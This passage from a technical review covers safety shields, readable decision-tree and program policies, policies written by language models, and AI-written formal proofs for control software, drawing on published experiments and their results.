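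The agents in the top row had come to depend on the shield. Whether this happened varied with the random starting point, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield always carries this risk. In three dimensions, the agents trained with the simulating shield and a penalty succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the shield.

Agents can also depend on the shield in ways that success rates don't show. The agents that trained with the formula and no penalty docked almost as often with the shield off, but they broke a speed limit in 155 of 230 steps on average. With the shield on, it intervened in 242 of 349 steps. For the agents that had trained with a penalty, it intervened about once per attempt, but their attempts lasted 710 steps on average, roughly twice as long.

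If the shield always stays on, relying on it does not necessarily reduce performance and may even save time. This reliance matters more to the auditor, because a shield that has to work 242 times per docking has far more chances to fail.

Hamilton and colleagues also found reason to distrust favourable results about shields. Some of the published comparisons they tried to replicate had given only the shielded agents easier starting positions, or had tuned only those agents. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences. In their own experiments, the training method that did best most consistently used no shield, only a penalty for violations. However, they judged each method by its agents' performance with the shield off, and a product with a permanent shield would not operate that way.

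### Why a shield can speed up learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only part of their surroundings. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. To build the shield, engineers need to know which events are possible but not how likely they are.

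In six simulated tasks, Carr and colleagues found that shields could make learning faster and the final policy better. They explain why with an agent that has to choose between three regions. Region A is a dead end, B always leads to the goal, and C leads to it with a small risk of disaster. An agent that starts by choosing at random enters B in only a third of its attempts. It may take a long time to learn that A never leads to the goal, or that C is dangerous. A shield that blocks A and C sends every attempt into B.

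A shield that has to allow for every possible state can also be too strict. Carr and colleagues therefore tried removing the shield after training, and the agents kept their better performance if it was removed gradually. Agents whose shield is switched off suddenly tend to keep relying on it too much. Removing the shield ends the excessive strictness but also the guarantee, so it suits tasks where a failure would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

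*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that policies trained with a shield also waited longer between control actions, which reduces communication. The policies choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the shield and the penalty for needing it during training shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone. The cart and the drone also became less stable. Because the experiment removed the shield and the penalty together, it can't show how much each contributed.

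### Little evidence from real machines

Most of this evidence comes from simulations of simple machines. Krasowski and colleagues identified 47 studies of learning with hard safety guarantees, and only a handful included physical experiments, on machines such as a robot arm and a small model racing car. Hardware tests in Krasowski's dissertation showed that two of her methods can do their calculations in real time, but a shield that is fast enough can still be far too strict.

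None of these experiments measured how much a shield reduces performance in a certified product. Auto GCAS has a long record in service, but its designers put avoiding interference ahead of preventing crashes, so its record doesn't show how much a stricter shield would reduce performance. NVIDIA's descriptions of the Mercedes-Benz CLA don't include how much time the conventional stack adds to a journey.

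A manufacturer could estimate from its own logs how often the shield is too strict. If the car records every action that the shield rejects, engineers can replay those moments in a detailed simulator and count how many of the rejected actions would have been safe. The count would be only as accurate as the simulator, but it would show which assumptions, such as the 4 m/s² of braking, cause the most unnecessary rejections.

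## How much performance is lost when the policy itself must be readable?

Engineers can make the whole policy readable instead of putting a shield around an unreadable one. They usually choose a decision tree (a series of yes/no questions that ends in an action), a formula or a short program. An auditor could then read the logic behind everything the car does, including when no shield would step in.

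As with a shield, some of the performance loss may come from requiring the policy to be readable, and some from failing to find the best readable policy. Most experiments measure the two losses together.

### Copying a network into a tree

It is hard to learn a good tree by trial and error, so researchers often train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER:

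1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the record, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
3. Fit a tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree control the system, and record the states it reaches along with the action the network would have chosen in each.
5. Add these to the record, repeat from step 2, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

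In step 2, VIPER weights each state by the gap between the network's estimates for the best and worst actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding speed on an empty road scores −2 and braking scores −5, a gap of 3. At 23.5 metres from an obstacle, braking scores −10 and holding speed scores −1,000, a gap of 990. VIPER would pick the second state 330 times as often, so the tree learns to brake near the obstacle even if it makes mistakes on the empty road. Step 4 matters because the tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited.

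| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible, and the half-cheetah tree lost only about 4%. Good performance can still require a large tree. In Atari Pong, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20, one point short of perfect, and gaining that point took a tree six times as large. Without the weighting, a similar method needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

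The simplified Pong tree played perfectly in tests, but Bastani and colleagues used a proof tool to show that its paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. They found the part of the tree responsible, added one question at the top, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. They couldn't say whether the network had other faults.

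### Racing with a short program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) copied a network into a program that drives a simulated racing car. They supplied a template in which "if" statements choose between PID formulas, the type some insulin pumps use, and a search filled in the conditions and numbers. The resulting accelerator program uses only 2 of the 29 available sensors. It sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track.

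The program took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier track, 13% longer than the network's 54.3, and 159 seconds on the harder one, 45% longer than the network's 110. Some of that loss may come from the search. When Verma and colleagues searched without a network to imitate, the best program on the easier track took over two minutes per lap, and on the harder track twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish.

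The program was slower than the network but seemed to handle new tracks better. It finished all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program succeeded because it drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Only 4 of 15 learned to complete the harder training track, but all four then finished both of the new tracks paired with it. These four averaged 144 seconds per lap on the training track.

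The program was about 10% slower than these more cautious networks on the harder track, rather than 45%. On the easier track it was faster, at 61 seconds against 77. Much of the apparent loss in performance from readability came from a difference in how much risk each policy took.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people too readily assume that readable models are less accurate. Her evidence came mainly from predictions based on tables of data whose columns already mean something. In one example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial model that may use more than 130 factors, at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. Rudin reasoned that many different models often fit such data about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least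 one is likely to be simple.

She also objected to keeping an unreadable model and explaining it with a readable one, because the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. The same objection applies to trees extracted from networks. In a simulated spacecraft landing task, *ReShap* (2026) reports a tree that chose the same action as the network in 78% of states. An auditor who read the tree to learn about the network would be misled in the other 22%, so the audit is sound only if the tree itself controls the spacecraft.

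For control tasks with a few meaningful inputs, Rudin's view holds up fairly well. Bastani and colleagues' small trees lost no performance as measured by their tasks' scores, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes formulas that outperformed networks trained by seven standard methods. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 possible actions, *ReShap*'s trees reached 98.9% of one network's score and 102.7% of another's.

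But performance depends heavily on the form of the policy. In the landing task, *ReShap*'s trees kept only 45.6% and 81.8% of the two networks' scores. Logistic regression, which here picks an action using weighted sums of the inputs, reached 198.4% and 99.1%. Because such a simple policy nearly doubled the first network's score, that network was probably poor, and the comparison with it is little guide to the best achievable performance. The regression also agreed with that network less often than the tree did, despite scoring much higher, which shows that measuring agreement is a bad substitute for testing the policy.

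A decision tree performs poorly when its tests don't suit the task. The earlier braking rule, "brake if the distance is less than 1.4 times the speed", is one line as a formula, but a tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed number can only approximate it in steps. To stay within a metre of the rule at speeds up to 30 m/s, the tree would need about 21 speed ranges, each with its own distance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this problem by allowing tests that combine inputs, and reports that its trees match the networks they copy. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that no single form of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A regulator who required decision trees everywhere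 would therefore lose performance on some tasks without gaining readability.

A readable policy can also score well and still control less smoothly than the network. A tree with a fixed action at the end of each branch can command only a few levels of force, so it pushes the cart one way and then abruptly the other. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that such a tree keeps the pole up but doesn't hold it as steady as the network does. A car that braked like this would be uncomfortable for its passengers even if it never hit anything.

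Camera images are a much harder test of Rudin's argument. One Atari frame contains 100,800 colour values, and a question about any one of them is meaningless, since the ball may be somewhere else in the next frame. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree avoids the problem by using seven numbers extracted from the image, such as the ball's position and speed. Verma and colleagues also used only inputs that already had a meaning. In a real car, a network would have to find the pedestrians first, so the readable part would begin after the step that is hardest to audit. These results are therefore good evidence that the planning part of a modular driving system could be readable, but hardly evidence about end-to-end systems.

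Newer written rules might have closed part of the gap between TCAS II and the ACAS X table, so the table's advantage is not a clear counterexample to Rudin either.

### When a readable form stops being readable

The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are endings and the rest are questions. If the tree is well balanced, an investigator can quickly trace any one decision in about 13 questions. Reading the whole policy at one minute per ending would take 81 hours, and the reader would forget the early parts before finishing. Like Schratter and colleagues' table of 1.5 million states, the tree is readable only one entry at a time.

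Some of this size may be unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance as well as possible, so better searches could make trees smaller without making them worse. A task with many joints or sensors may still need a long description.

Another way to shorten a policy is to make only part of it readable. In the submarine game Seaquest, one earlier readable policy had 16 rules and needed about 24 checks per decision. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) cuts this to between two and four rules and about three checks. Its rules only choose between skills, which might be named "surface" or "attack", and neural networks carry the skills out. An auditor can see which skill the policy selects and why, but not what the network will then do.

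Short formulas can be difficult too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives this rule for choosing the next job in a factory:

if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, use the heuristic MWR.

The sum is easy to calculate, and the signs show which way each input pushes the decision. But few people could look at a busy factory and predict whether the sum will be positive or negative.

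Researchers could test whether people can predict a policy's actions, but they rarely do. Kohler and colleagues point out that such studies are expensive and that there is no agreed definition of a readable policy, so many papers count rules or nodes instead. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) states that studies with people have consistently favoured trees over neural policies. It cites two works for this claim, a position paper about classifiers and a conceptual essay, but neither includes a test of people on controllers.

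The best-known experiments concern predictions. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people models that estimated the prices of New York apartments. People were best at predicting a model's output when they could see a formula with only two inputs. But people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If the same is true of control policies, an auditor who can read a policy should still test it.

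### When a language model writes the policy

A language model can write a policy directly as code, without copying a neural network. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python programs to play six Atari games. After each game, the model received a record of the play and the score, then revised its program.

One Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, kept arriving late and lost by 8 points. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and halved the program's error tolerance, and the revised program won the next game by 18. An auditor could understand the fault and the repair by reading a couple of lines of code, which is rarely possible when a developer retrains a network.

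The programs beat a network trained for 20 million steps on three games and lost to it on the other three, including Pong. They needed far less training, with the Pong program taking about 25,000 steps to find, and they chose actions about seven times as fast. However, Ahmed and colleagues report the best single game in each run, whereas an auditor would care more about the worst. Like the earlier readable policies, the programs also received a list of objects with positions and speeds, so they didn't have to interpret the image.

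Revising the code often made it worse. In 72% of the games, the revised program scored below the best earlier program from the same run. Reading the changes does not protect against this unless someone also repeats the tests.

Changes to a program's constants alone are easier to follow. Ahmed and colleagues altered the physics of the game Flappy Bird in eight ways. Where a program failed, they adjusted only its constants, which fully restored performance in three of the five failing cases. This did not help when they reversed gravity, because the program then needed different logic.

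For walking and running robots in simulation, the model writes only a list of quantities to calculate, such as a sine wave that sets the rhythm of the gait. A search then fits the weights that turn these quantities into forces at each joint. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. Each quantity has a meaning, but the behaviour depends on a grid of fitted weights, so the policy partly resembles a neural network. In *HuGo* (2026), the written code tells a humanoid robot where to walk and where to put its hand, and a separate controller moves the joints.

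### What proofs can add

A language model can also write proofs about code. The model's reliability matters little, because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. If the model makes up a proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem used existing test programs for 123 open-source libraries and had the model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code. The proofs show that each of 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a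 few weeks.

That would have been valuable in several of the cases described earlier, but the proofs have limits that matter for control software. They assume that the program does one thing at a time, so they would not cover a fault like the one in Tyler, Texas, where two parts of the Therac-25's program ran at once. They also assume that the processor and operating system behave as modelled, so they would not cover a corrupted bit like the one that could stop Toyota's Task X. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still cause an accident if its specification is unsafe, as with MCAS, which did what its specification required.

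Proofs can also show that a program does what it is supposed to do. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that the software behind the messaging app Signal has key security properties. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what the software should achieve. People have to check those lines, but not the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof that the AI agents wrote.

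Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that mistakes now go unnoticed in the formal specification. In one of their examples, a tool translated a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became true only because it covered no cases, and a checker would accept a proof of it. A proof about a braking policy could be just as empty if its assumptions matched no real road.

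So far, researchers have mostly developed AI-written policies and AI-written proofs separately. Ahmed and colleagues tested their controllers by having them play games, while the large proofs concern libraries and messaging. Bastani and colleagues' proof that a decision tree never loses at simplified Pong shows how the two could be combined, since it covers both the policy and the motion of the ball.

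If such proofs become easy to produce for real controllers, engineers may not have to keep the policy short. A checker can handle thousands of nodes, so they could keep the 9,757-node tree and its performance. The auditor would read the requirement and the model of the machine instead of the policy. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, these might take a page, but for a car in city traffic they could easily be longer than the policy.
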